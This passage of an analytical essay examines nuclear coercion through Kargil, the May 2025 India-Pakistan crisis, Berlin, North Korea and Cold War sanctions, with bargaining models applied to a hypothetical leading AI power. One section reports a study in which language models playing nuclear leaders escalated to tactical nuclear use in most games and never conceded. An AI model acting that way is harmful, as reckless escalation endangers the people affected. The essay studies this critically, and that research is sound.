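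India chose to fight, but only on its own side of the Line of Control. The government forbade the air force to cross it, even after two fighters and a helicopter were lost in the first days of the air campaign. Indian infantry attacked uphill against prepared positions instead of cutting the supply routes behind them.

Scholars still disagree about why India accepted this handicap. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, set out the two main explanations. S. Paul Kapur argues that the government wanted international support, relying on the testimony of V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time. Sumit Ganguly finds this implausible for a government that faced an angry public and an election, and infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons held India back. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also considers nuclear deterrence the most compelling explanation for the absence of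 full-scale war. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the matter. The explanations also overlap, since foreign governments wanted India to show restraint partly out of fear of a nuclear war.

In late May, Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, gave a nuclear signal when he warned that his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory. Bruce Riedel, an aide to President Clinton, later wrote that the United States had seen signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear forces. Pakistani officials have denied making such preparations.

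India recaptured several important peaks in June and early July. On July 4, Clinton told Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that he would not help unless Pakistan withdrew, and Sharif agreed. The fighting, which killed more than 1,000 people, ended later that month. Pakistan had lost almost everything it had seized and considerable diplomatic standing, and the army overthrew Sharif in October. India restored the old line and won unusually clear American support for it, but lost more than 500 soldiers.

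An Indian government review concluded that a major conventional war might still be possible, but that Pakistan had exploited the room for conflict below the nuclear threshold. Krepon treats this as partial confirmation of the paradox. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur, 2005) raises a serious difficulty with that reading. Pakistan was the weaker side, so if both governments had been confident that a conventional war would stay conventional, India could have used its larger army freely and Pakistan should have been afraid to start a conflict. Pakistan's boldness makes more sense if nuclear escalation was a real danger and Pakistan expected India to fear it more.

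In Robert Powell's 2015 model, which Bailo and Goldsmith use as a guide, an attacker that commits more conventional force is more likely to win if the war stays limited, but it also makes nuclear war more likely. A strong state that cares only moderately about the dispute will therefore hold back some of its force. That restraint lets a weaker state that cares more attempt a small attack it would otherwise be too afraid to make. India's restraint gave Pakistan such an opening at Kargil, but Pakistan couldn't keep the ground it took because India found a way to win without crossing the Line of Control.

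### May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and, shortly after midnight on May 7, struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure. Five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four were in Punjab, Pakistan's political and economic heartland. India had not attacked so deep in Punjab since the two countries' 1971 war.

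The Stimson Center paper argues that India mainly wanted to send a coercive signal, since Pakistan had had two weeks to empty the buildings. Two of the targets, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, had decades-old links to anti-Indian militant groups, and many observers had thought them too sensitive to hit. By bombing them, India showed that it could strike anywhere in Pakistan in response to terrorism in Kashmir. It spared Pakistani military targets that night to show restraint.

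That choice may have contributed to India's losses, because it left Pakistan's air defenses intact. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* puts the number at four, and the Stimson Center paper finds supporting evidence for up to four. The fighting might have ended there, with India having punished Pakistan and Pakistan having inflicted losses in return. Instead, waves of drones attacked India over the next two nights. Pakistan denied sending them, so many Pakistanis saw India's retaliatory strikes on Pakistani air-defense radars as new aggression, though India considered them a measured reply.

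The heaviest exchange came on the night of May 9–10. India struck at least 11 sites, most of them airbases. One was Nur Khan, beside Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. The explosions at the base were loud enough to wake people in Islamabad. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, but they appear to have done little damage.

Both sides still limited the fighting. Neither is known to have flown a piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and neither tried to seize territory. Fewer than 200 people died in the four days, many of them from shelling along the Line of Control.

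Open nuclear signaling was lighter than in many earlier crises between the two countries. On the morning of May 10, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later the defense minister said no meeting was scheduled. The strike on Nur Khan may have been more dangerous than either announcement. The base is just over a mile from the organization that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Clary told the reporters that the attack may have looked more threatening to Pakistan than India intended. After what CNN called "alarming intelligence", whose content is still unknown, Vice President Vance had already telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, before that night's strikes.

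Secretary of State Marco Rubio then spoke to Pakistan's army chief, and Pakistani officers repeatedly tried to reach their Indian counterparts by hotline. The two militaries agreed to a ceasefire on the afternoon of May 10. India insists that it settled the matter directly with Pakistan. The Stimson Center paper gives the United States a major role, alongside the shock of the previous night and Pakistan's sense that it had hit back. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) analyzes the ending in terms of "mutual confidence", each side's belief that the other won't force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation. Both governments claimed victory.

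India gained no territory, but it showed that it could bomb Pakistan's Punjab province and survive the consequences. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* notes that India had raided across the Line of Control in 2016 and carried out an airstrike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019. India's response went further each time, but the earlier responses did not prevent another crisis.

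### The Indus Waters Treaty

India had begun with non-military pressure. On April 23, the day after the Pahalgam attack, it put the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. The treaty gives Pakistan most of the water from the three western rivers of the Indus system and gives India the three eastern ones. The agreement had survived every previous war and crisis between the two countries.

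Pakistan's General Kidwai had reportedly linked economic strangling to nuclear use, and cutting off the Indus was one of his examples. But suspending the treaty doesn't stop the rivers, because India lacks the dams and canals to hold back or divert more than a small part of the western rivers' flow and would need years to build them. In the meantime it could stop sharing data on river levels, empty and refill its existing reservoirs when it liked, and plan new projects without Pakistan's consent. These steps can hurt farmers at sowing time or leave them less warning of floods.

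Pakistan had threatened war only if India diverted the water, and it did not go to war over the suspension itself. The ceasefire didn't reverse the suspension, and in June 2025 India's home minister, Amit Shah, said India would never restore the treaty.

The suspension has lasted much longer than the bombing, probably because India could carry it out alone. It is still only a modest success, because India stopped honoring an agreement without getting the change in Pakistani behavior it had demanded. Pakistan's restraint in 2025 also does not show how it would respond if India built the works needed to cut the flow.

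### The statistical dispute

Political scientists have also looked for the paradox in large datasets. They usually count dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) and test whether nuclear-armed pairs fight more or less often than other pairs.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states across the whole international system and separated wars from lesser disputes. He found that when both states have nuclear weapons, the odds of war fall steeply but the weapons allow more risk-taking in low-intensity disputes, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. When only one state has them, he found that both disputes and war become more likely.

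Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they considered more appropriate and controlled for earlier conflict between each pair of states. The result largely disappeared. Pairs with two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war, and were no more or less prone to low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state did not have more war but did have more low-level conflict, apparently because states widen their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons.

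The earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. A number that large is suspect because standard models tend to produce such figures when one category contains few wars or none, which makes the estimated odds keep shrinking toward zero. Kargil is the only fight between nuclear states that normally counts as a war, which by convention requires 1,000 battle deaths. With so few cases, Bell and Miller's failure to find a significant effect doesn't show that there is none.

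It also matters which pairs of states are compared. Bailo and Goldsmith compiled 566,221 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) from 1954 to 2010, and both states had nuclear weapons in only 1,115 of them. Some of those nuclear pairs, such as Britain and France, are allies. Many of the other pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have no reason to fight, so they are poor evidence of what India and Pakistan would have done without nuclear weapons.

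Bailo and Goldsmith therefore built an artificial twin for each of three rivalries by blending other pairs of states whose record of conflict matched the rivalry's before both rivals had nuclear weapons. They compared each rivalry with its twin in later years. India and Pakistan fought more than their twin, but China and India did not, and neither did the United States and North Korea. Bailo and Goldsmith read Powell's model as implying that the imbalance of power and resolve between the United States and North Korea should produce more fighting.

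Other researchers think the tests measured the wrong thing. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, looks at the stability of the nuclear balance, since two states can both have nuclear weapons without a stable balance between them. In his model, conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first, which supports Snyder. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, count indirect as well as direct conflicts and find that nuclear-armed pairs are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. If that holds up, much of the instability Snyder described may have taken the form of proxy wars.

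### How much force, and for what

The three conflicts show that a nuclear state may lose hundreds of soldiers, or have airbases near its capital bombed, without using nuclear weapons. But the attackers behaved much as Jervis would expect. They chose small objectives and accepted a way to end the fighting once the danger grew, and none of them forced a lasting political concession.

Counting only open fighting probably understates what states gain from limited force, because a fait accompli that the victim accepts never becomes a war. In 2020, for example, Chinese troops blocked Indian patrols in several parts of Ladakh, and more than twenty soldiers died in a brawl without gunfire. India sent tens of thousands of troops to the area but did not try to drive the Chinese out by force. Its patrols lost access to some of the ground for more than four years, until an agreement in October 2024 restored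 part of that access.

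## Berlin and North Korea: answering pressure by raising the risk of war

India and Pakistan both tried to keep their fighting limited in 1999 and 2025. A nuclear state that is losing a dispute can instead make the confrontation harder to control, so that the stronger side has to weigh the chance of a nuclear war that neither side wants. The balance of nerves depends on this move, and a poor state can make it against a far richer one.

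### The threat that leaves something to chance

A government can't credibly threaten to destroy itself over a border post. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called his way around this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state threatens a risk of war rather than war itself. It takes a step that makes nuclear war more likely, because an accident, a misreading or a frightened officer could then start one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two climbers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but if one moves closer to the edge, a fatal slip becomes more likely, and the other may give in to avoid it.

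Governments can raise the risk of nuclear war by putting nuclear forces on alert, letting junior commanders decide whether to fire, or sending troops where they may clash with the other side's. Both sides face this risk, so the dispute becomes a competition in risk-taking, won by the side willing to accept the greater chance of nuclear war.

Leaders don't have to be reckless to raise the risk of war. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) stresses that states do so reluctantly, because backing down looks even worse. It cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading American officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could come without anyone coldly deciding to start it, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to limit Soviet options.

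### How much risk a stake is worth

Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike it will run in order to prevail. The simplest version takes one line of algebra. Let v be what a state loses by giving in and D what it loses in a nuclear war, both compared with winning the dispute. Let r be the chance that holding out leads to war. Giving in costs v for certain. Holding out costs D with probability r, or rD on average, if the other side gives way whenever war doesn't come. The state should therefore hold out as long as

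r < v / D.

Suppose that an AI leader presses a rival to accept foreign inspectors in its data centers. Nuclear war would be a loss of 100 for each side. Keeping the inspectors out is worth 5 to the rival, and getting them in is worth 1 to the leader, so the rival will tolerate a 5 percent risk of war and the leader only 1 percent. If the rival can raise the risk to 3 percent, each side faces an expected loss of 3. The leader should then stop pressing, because that loss exceeds what it would gain from inspections, while the rival should keep refusing, because the loss is smaller than the value of keeping inspectors out.

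The rival prevails only if it can credibly create a risk of war between 1 and 5 percent. The leader will ignore a smaller risk. The rival would rather give in than run a larger one, and a leader that knows this will not back down.

Missile defense would lower the leader's D and so raise its limit. Powell concluded in 2003 that a national missile defense would make a small nuclear opponent only slightly more likely to back down, unless the defense was very good. He also expected any defense that was not extremely effective to make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, because a better-protected United States would press its interests harder.

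Powell argues that there is no crisis if both sides know which of them is more resolute, because the less resolute side sees that it would lose and doesn't start one. Crises happen when each side thinks the other may give way first. The record of past crises is therefore a skewed sample for judging what an AI leader could get, since it leaves out the demands that nobody dared to make and those that rivals quietly granted.

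The rule also leaves out conventional forces. The Powell model that scholars apply to Kargil, from *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), includes them and generally predicts restraint. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, reaches a result more favorable to a strong state. In his model, the danger of accidental nuclear war grows with the length of the fighting, and lopsided wars end sooner. To put invented numbers into his formula, suppose that fighting carries a 2 percent risk of nuclear war per month. A war between equals that lasts about a month then has roughly a 2 percent chance of going nuclear. If one side is 95 percent certain to win, the war lasts about six days and the chance falls to about 0.4 percent.

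An AI leader with far better conventional forces than its rival might therefore run less risk in a short clash than an evenly matched state would. But Schram assumes that neither side believes its survival is at stake, and he leaves open whether a crushing opening attack would provoke nuclear use.

### Salami tactics

A stronger side can also get around its rival's resolve with salami tactics, which means taking a large gain in slices, each too small to be worth fighting over. In *Salami Tactics* (2021), the political scientist Richard Maass traces the term to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the late 1940s of getting his rivals to cut off pieces of their own party. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, says children invented the tactic. A child told not to go in the water, he writes, will sit on the bank with bare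 feet in it, then stand up, then start to wade.

If the leader splits its demand for inspectors into 25 slices of equal value to each side, each slice is worth 0.2 to the rival and 0.04 to the leader. One slice might be a questionnaire about electricity use, and another a single visit to one site. The rival will now accept a risk of war of at most 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500, and must create a risk above 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,500, to make the leader back down. The rival still cares five times as much as the leader, so in theory it should prevail.

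In practice, no government can set the risk that precisely. Nobody knows whether putting bombers on alert adds a 1 in 100 chance of war or a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the chance is 1 in 100, the rival would lose 1 on average to save 0.2, and the leader has good reason to doubt that it would take that risk. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the leader may not notice it. The rival can't sensibly defend anything worth less than 1 if the smallest risk it can create is 1 in 100, so the leader could then take the whole demand in six slices.

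The rival's best reply is to refuse to value each slice on its own. If it can convince the leader that it sees the questionnaire as the start of the whole program, its stake is 5 again and a 3 percent risk is worth running. Schelling similarly wrote that the United States could not give up California and still persuade the Soviets that it would fight for Texas. He also thought a state could discourage slicing by sometimes reacting where it didn't need to. Even when a state has no reputation for reacting this way, its opponent can slice too far, as the Soviets found in Cuba in 1962. Small risks also add up over many demands.

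Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, adds that the method appeals most when retaliation would be damaging, when the victim probably could not reverse the loss, and when the expansionist state can calm fears about what it will take next. An AI leader would find it hard to calm those fears if its lead kept growing.

Slow economic pressure works in a similar way, because no single moment calls for a violent response. Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. France had no nuclear weapons then and depended completely on those supplies, so it was easier to coerce than a nuclear rival would be.

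### Berlin, 1958–61

West Berlin was an American, British and French enclave about 100 miles inside Communist East Germany. On November 27, 1958, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the three Western powers six months to withdraw their troops and accept West Berlin as a demilitarized "free city". If they refused, he threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes into the city.

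Khrushchev's plan would have left the first violent move to the West. If East German guards blocked a military convoy, the Western powers would have to shoot their way through or turn back. In a story Schelling repeats, someone reminds Khrushchev that Berlin isn't worth a war to him either. Khrushchev agrees, but points out that the West would be the side crossing a frontier.

Khrushchev's threat could also be carried out in small steps. The first might only be that East German officials replaced Soviet ones in stamping the convoy's papers. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, suggested in November 1958 that the West could treat the East Germans as agents of the Soviet Union. That would have avoided a fight over who stamped the papers, but it would also have been a small step toward recognizing East Germany.

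The West answered with a tripwire, a force too small to win but whose destruction would almost certainly bring in the rest of the army. Schelling counted about 7,000 American soldiers among the 12,000 Allied troops in Berlin. They couldn't have held the city. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and in a way that would make it nearly impossible for Washington not to fight on.

Khrushchev let his deadline pass in May 1959 while the foreign ministers talked, then set a new one when he met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. Schelling noted that a threat meant to make someone act needs a deadline, or the target can wait. Khrushchev also pointed to his stronger local forces. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), he told the American statesman John McCloy that he would answer one new division in Germany with two, and a mobilization with 150 to 200 divisions.

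*Threading the Needle* argues that such conventional threats work against a nuclear opponent only if the challenger has a military option that can succeed while staying limited, and a second-strike capability strong enough to deter the target from escalating in reply. Khrushchev had neither, because the garrison meant that seizing West Berlin couldn't stay a small operation, and the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States.

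On July 25, 1961, Kennedy announced a larger army and said the United States would defend the Western presence in West Berlin, access to it, and the freedom of its people. He made no similar promise about East Berlin. On the night of August 12–13, East German forces closed the border between East and West Berlin with barbed wire. They soon began replacing the wire with a concrete wall and reduced the number of crossing points in stages. Well over two million people had left East Germany since 1949, many of them through Berlin, and the Wall stopped most further departures.

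The Western powers protested but left the Wall standing. Schelling thought they had a clear obligation to West Berlin and a vague one to the city as a whole, and that the Soviets probably expected them to interpret their obligations in a way that didn't require a fight. He thought the United States still lost something by not acting, because some people had expected it to act.

The United States used small steps too. A week after the border closed, Kennedy sent about 1,500 soldiers down the autobahn to West Berlin to show that the road was still open. In October, when East German guards demanded papers from an American diplomat crossing into East Berlin, armed American soldiers escorted him through. On October 27, Soviet and American tanks lined up on either side of Checkpoint Charlie, the main crossing point for foreigners, and stayed there for about 16 hours. After a private exchange between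 Kennedy and Khrushchev, the Soviet tanks pulled back a few yards, the American tanks did the same, and both sides then withdrew. Khrushchev had dropped his second deadline ten days before the standoff.

Each side kept what it cared about most. The West stayed in West Berlin, and the Soviet Union stopped East Germany from losing its workforce. The outcome is fairly good evidence for the balance of resolve, because Kennedy had named his vital interests before they were tested, so we don't have to infer them from what he later defended. It is weaker evidence about equally armed rivals. American nuclear forces were far superior in 1961, and Khrushchev may have dropped his deadlines for that reason, although a war would still have devastated Western Europe. The failure of his ultimatums also fits the skepticism about nuclear coercion in Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Standoffs*.

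### North Korea since 2006

The gap in wealth between a coercing side and a nuclear-armed target is largest in the case of North Korea. South Korea's central bank put North Korea's national income in 2024 at the equivalent of about $32 billion. The American and South Korean economies together produced about $31 trillion, nearly a thousand times as much. Yet the two allies and the United Nations have not persuaded North Korea to give up the nuclear weapons it first tested on October 9, 2006.

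The UN Security Council responded to the tests with progressively harsher sanctions:

| Sanctions | What prompted them | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and missile technology, and on selling North Korea luxury goods |
| June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Ban on nearly all arms exports, wider cargo inspections |
| January and March 2013 | Satellite launch, third nuclear test | Tighter limits on banking and cash transfers |
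| March and November 2016 | Fourth and fifth nuclear tests | Inspection of all cargo, then a cap on coal exports |
| August to December 2017 | Long-range missile tests, sixth nuclear test | Bans on coal, iron, seafood and textile exports, a cap on refined oil, the return of workers from abroad |

The early rounds of sanctions targeted mainly weapons and the elite and did little damage to the wider economy, but the last rounds did a great deal. North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80 percent in 2018, and the South Korean central bank estimates that the economy shrank by about 4 percent that year.

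Kim Jong Un suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests in April 2018 and met President Trump in June. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the UN lifted the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump refused. The offer suggests that the sanctions were hurting North Korea. But they may not explain why Kim paused testing, because he had already declared his nuclear force complete. He resumed long-range tests in 2022, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that North Korea is still expanding its arsenal.

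Financial pressure had produced a limited concession once before. In 2005 the US Treasury acted against Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, which then froze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea boycotted disarmament talks and tested its first nuclear weapon. In 2007, after the United States agreed to help it recover the money, North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and other benefits, but the deal collapsed within two years.

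Nuclear weapons don't explain all of this resistance. North Korean artillery could already hit Seoul in 1994, when the Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon and decided not to. China has accounted for more than 90 percent of North Korea's recorded trade in most recent years and has never wanted its neighbor to collapse. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further UN sanctions, and in 2024 Russia ended the work of the UN experts who monitored the existing ones. Even a leader that is a thousand times richer can't cut a rival off from goods that another country is willing to supply.

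The demand that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons was also among the most severe. North Korean officials often say that Iraq and Libya fell because they had no nuclear weapons, so giving up the arsenal looks to them like risking the government's survival. Lieber and Press, two scholars of nuclear strategy, note that many countries now rely on nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces. North Korea is probably the clearest example, and it has acted as if it expected others to fear escalation more than it does. In 2010 South Korea blamed it for sinking a South Korean warship and killing 46 sailors. Later that year, North Korea shelled a South Korean island, and South Korea returned fire but did not start a wider war.

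North Korea's weapons have not protected its trade, though. It called the sanctions of December 2017 an act of war but did not go to war over them. Outside powers could therefore deny it most of its legal export income for years without provoking nuclear use, but they could not make it disarm through that pressure.

### Handing the threat to a machine

A weaker state might try to make its threats more believable by giving up control over them. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system known as Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a bunker the authority to launch. North Korea's 2022 law, as written, goes further by providing for an automatic strike. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that such threats could be more credible because a computer will carry them out regardless of the consequences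 unless somebody programs it not to.

Three survey experiments tested the idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, with Vladimir Putin making the final decision on whether to launch. In another, an AI system would launch automatically. All participants also answered questions about a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear use.

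- **The public, September 2023.** Among 800 British adults, automation raised the estimated chance that Russia would carry out its threat by 12.3 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to crossing Russia's red line was 20 percent with automation and 10.9 percent without it.
- **The public again, February 2024.** With about 1,060 people and wording that stressed the computer's role less, automation still made the threat more believable. Its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.
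- **Members of Parliament, October 2024.** The 117 MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions. Even so, they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated.

The MPs became more cautious without finding the threat more believable, which is odd. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. A sample of 117 isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects modest, and point out that a real government could gain by bluffing about such a system and would struggle to prove that it had built one.

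The experiment also tested a threat made to protect an invasion, whereas a rival facing an AI leader's economic pressure would be defending its own interests, which might make its threat easier to believe. But automation would do little against salami tactics, because the system's mistakes also endanger the state that builds it. If there is a 1 percent chance of a false launch during the dispute, and that launch leads to a nuclear war, the rival's expected loss from the system is 1 in the earlier example. The rival might accept that risk to protect a stake of 5, but not a slice worth 0.2.

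### A tournament of language models

To study escalation, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

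At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. When one model took a nuclear step, including threats and alerts, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75 percent of its games with a time limit, often by escalating sharply near the end.

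This is weak evidence about governments. Payne's states were fictional, their forces were stylized, and the games had winners and losers. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of each scenario. The results also differ from what leaders did in Berlin, where Khrushchev dropped two deadlines of his own and Kennedy accepted the Wall.

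## Western pressure on the Soviet Union and the end of the Cold War

North Korea has kept its government and its arsenal through decades of pressure, but the Soviet Union gave up far more, despite having tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Between 1988 and 1991 it cut its army, gave up control of its Eastern European allies, accepted a united Germany inside NATO and then broke up, all without a NATO attack. Some American writers conclude that the United States defeated the Soviet Union without fighting it, by denying it technology and forcing it to spend more than it could afford. If Western pressure was the cause, the Soviet case is a very strong precedent for an AI leader seeking to coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

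### Technology controls and the gas pipeline

The oldest instrument of pressure was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from Communist countries. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, but each country enforced them under its own laws, and some of the goods got through. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers.

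Soviet spies also stole a great deal of Western technology. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, cite Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, on how frustrated industrial spies became when Soviet factories couldn't use what they stole. If he was right, better access to Western technology would have helped the Soviet Union less than CoCom's designers feared.

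The sharpest dispute over economic pressure concerned a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In December 1981 Poland's Communist government declared martial law and crushed Solidarity, an independent trade union. The United States responded by banning American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 President Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign affiliates and to foreign companies using American licenses (Congressional Research Service, *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack*, 1982). European manufacturers were building the pipeline's turbines under license from General Electric, so Reagan was in effect ordering them to break their contracts. In a letter to Congress published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said his aim was reconciliation in Poland.

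The allies resisted. France ordered companies on its territory to deliver, Britain used a law that let it forbid firms to obey foreign trade orders, and West Germany and Italy backed their own manufacturers. Reagan had weakened his position the year before by ending an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union. A National Security Council paper on Poland had warned that economic leverage would work only if the alliance was united.

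Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982 because his own allies opposed them, not because of Moscow's nuclear weapons. Soviet gas was flowing through the pipeline by 1984.

In return, the allies agreed to a common approach to East-West trade. Reagan set out what he wanted from it in National Security Decision Directive 66 (NSDD-66), the White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982):

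- No purchases of Soviet gas beyond the amounts contracted from the pipeline's first strand.
- A longer CoCom list and better enforcement.
- Controls on advanced technology outside that list, including oil and gas equipment.
- Tighter terms on government-backed loans to Moscow.

These were mostly goals for further talks. The allies had committed to carrying out studies and to signing no new gas contracts during the study of alternatives.

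The sanctions on Poland itself lasted longer and had a better result. Reagan lifted the remaining ones in February 1987, after the Polish government declared an amnesty for political prisoners. *President Reagan lifts trading sanctions*, a news report from that month, says Polish exports to the United States had fallen from $427 million to about $250 million a year. Poland put the cost of the sanctions at $15 billion, which was probably an exaggeration. But Poland was a much easier target than the Soviet Union, because it had no nuclear weapons and owed the West $33.5 billion.

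### What the Reagan administration wanted

In January 1983 Reagan approved a broader strategy in NSDD-75, the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983). Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian on the National Security Council staff, drafted it, according to the State Department's official history. The directive set three tasks: to contain and over time reverse Soviet expansion, to promote change inside the Soviet system "within the narrow limits available to us", and to negotiate.

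The administration wanted to keep militarily useful technology from Moscow and to avoid subsidizing the Soviet economy, because subsidies would weaken the pressure for reform. It was willing to keep selling grain. It planned to loosen Moscow's hold on Eastern Europe by treating the more independent governments there better, and to keep the war in Afghanistan a heavy burden on the Soviet Union. The superpowers avoided fighting each other directly, but some 14,000 Soviet soldiers died in Afghanistan fighting guerrillas whom the United States helped to arm. The directive did not aim to bring down the Soviet Union, and it described the policy as one "for the long haul" that was unlikely to bring a rapid breakthrough.

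Meanwhile, American military spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in 1980 to about 6 percent in 1986. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defenses against nuclear missiles. The White House's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) gave the official rationale that deterrence by retaliation alone faced destabilizing factors in the next generation. Some of SDI's supporters also hoped that it would draw the Soviet Union into a technological race it couldn't afford.

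Gorbachev did worry about such a race. A week before his October 1986 summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that another round of the arms race was "beyond our capabilities" and that the Soviet Union would lose it. At the summit he would not agree to deep nuclear cuts unless Reagan confined SDI to the laboratory.

It's less clear that SDI cost the Soviet Union much money. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Soviet nuclear forces, found that the government approved a large package of responses in 1985, but many of the projects already existed and few got far. Soviet scientists advised that decoys and other countermeasures would be far cheaper than a similar missile defense. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

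### The Soviet economy in numbers

Estimates of the Soviet defense burden vary because prices in a planned economy meant little and the military budget was secret. Brooks and Wohlforth report the following:

| Who made the estimate | Military share of Soviet output |
|---|---|
| Oleg Baklanov, party secretary for the defense industry, late 1980s | Under 12% |
| Baklanov, when a former colleague questioned him later | Perhaps 15% |
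| The CIA, for 1980 | 15% |
| Clifford Gaddy, from the share of workers in the defense sector | 20% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, late 1980s | 20% |

Brooks and Wohlforth estimate that the Soviet Union spent 15 to 20 percent of its economic output on the military, which they describe as at least four times the American level. The United States spent 5 to 6 percent, so about three times seems closer. Either way, it was a very heavy burden for peacetime, but most of it predated Reagan. Leonid Brezhnev and his two successors capped the growth of military spending, and Gorbachev then planned an increase for 1986–90. If Reagan's build-up was meant to provoke a spending race, it had largely failed to do so by 1985.

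Soviet economic growth had been slowing since about 1960. The CIA estimated that it fell from around 5 percent a year in the late 1960s to around 2 percent in the early 1980s. Over the decade before Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster, which raised the ratio of American to Soviet output by roughly a tenth. The Soviet economy was never more than 57 percent the size of the American one, even by a CIA estimate that many economists consider too generous.

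The technology gap was wider still. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States 8.7 million. Brooks and Wohlforth think isolation was becoming a growing disadvantage, because Western and Japanese companies were sharing research and spreading production across borders, especially in electronics and aerospace. The Soviet Union had shut out foreign investment since the 1920s, and CoCom helped keep it isolated. In December 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told the American secretary of state, "We cannot continue to be isolated."

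Then the price of oil collapsed, from about $30 a barrel in November 1985 to little more than $10 the following summer. Oil and gas brought in most of the Soviet Union's hard currency. Yegor Gaidar, who later ran Russia's economic reforms, put the loss at about $20 billion a year. That looks too high, since the country's hard-currency exports totaled roughly $25 billion to $30 billion a year, but the loss was still serious. It came on top of Gorbachev's mistakes, including a costly investment drive and an anti-alcohol campaign that cut tax revenue. The budget deficit rose from 2.4 percent of GDP in 1986 to 11 percent in 1989. Even so, the CIA estimated that the economy grew by 1.5 percent in 1989, the year Eastern Europe broke away.

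### Was the pressure decisive?

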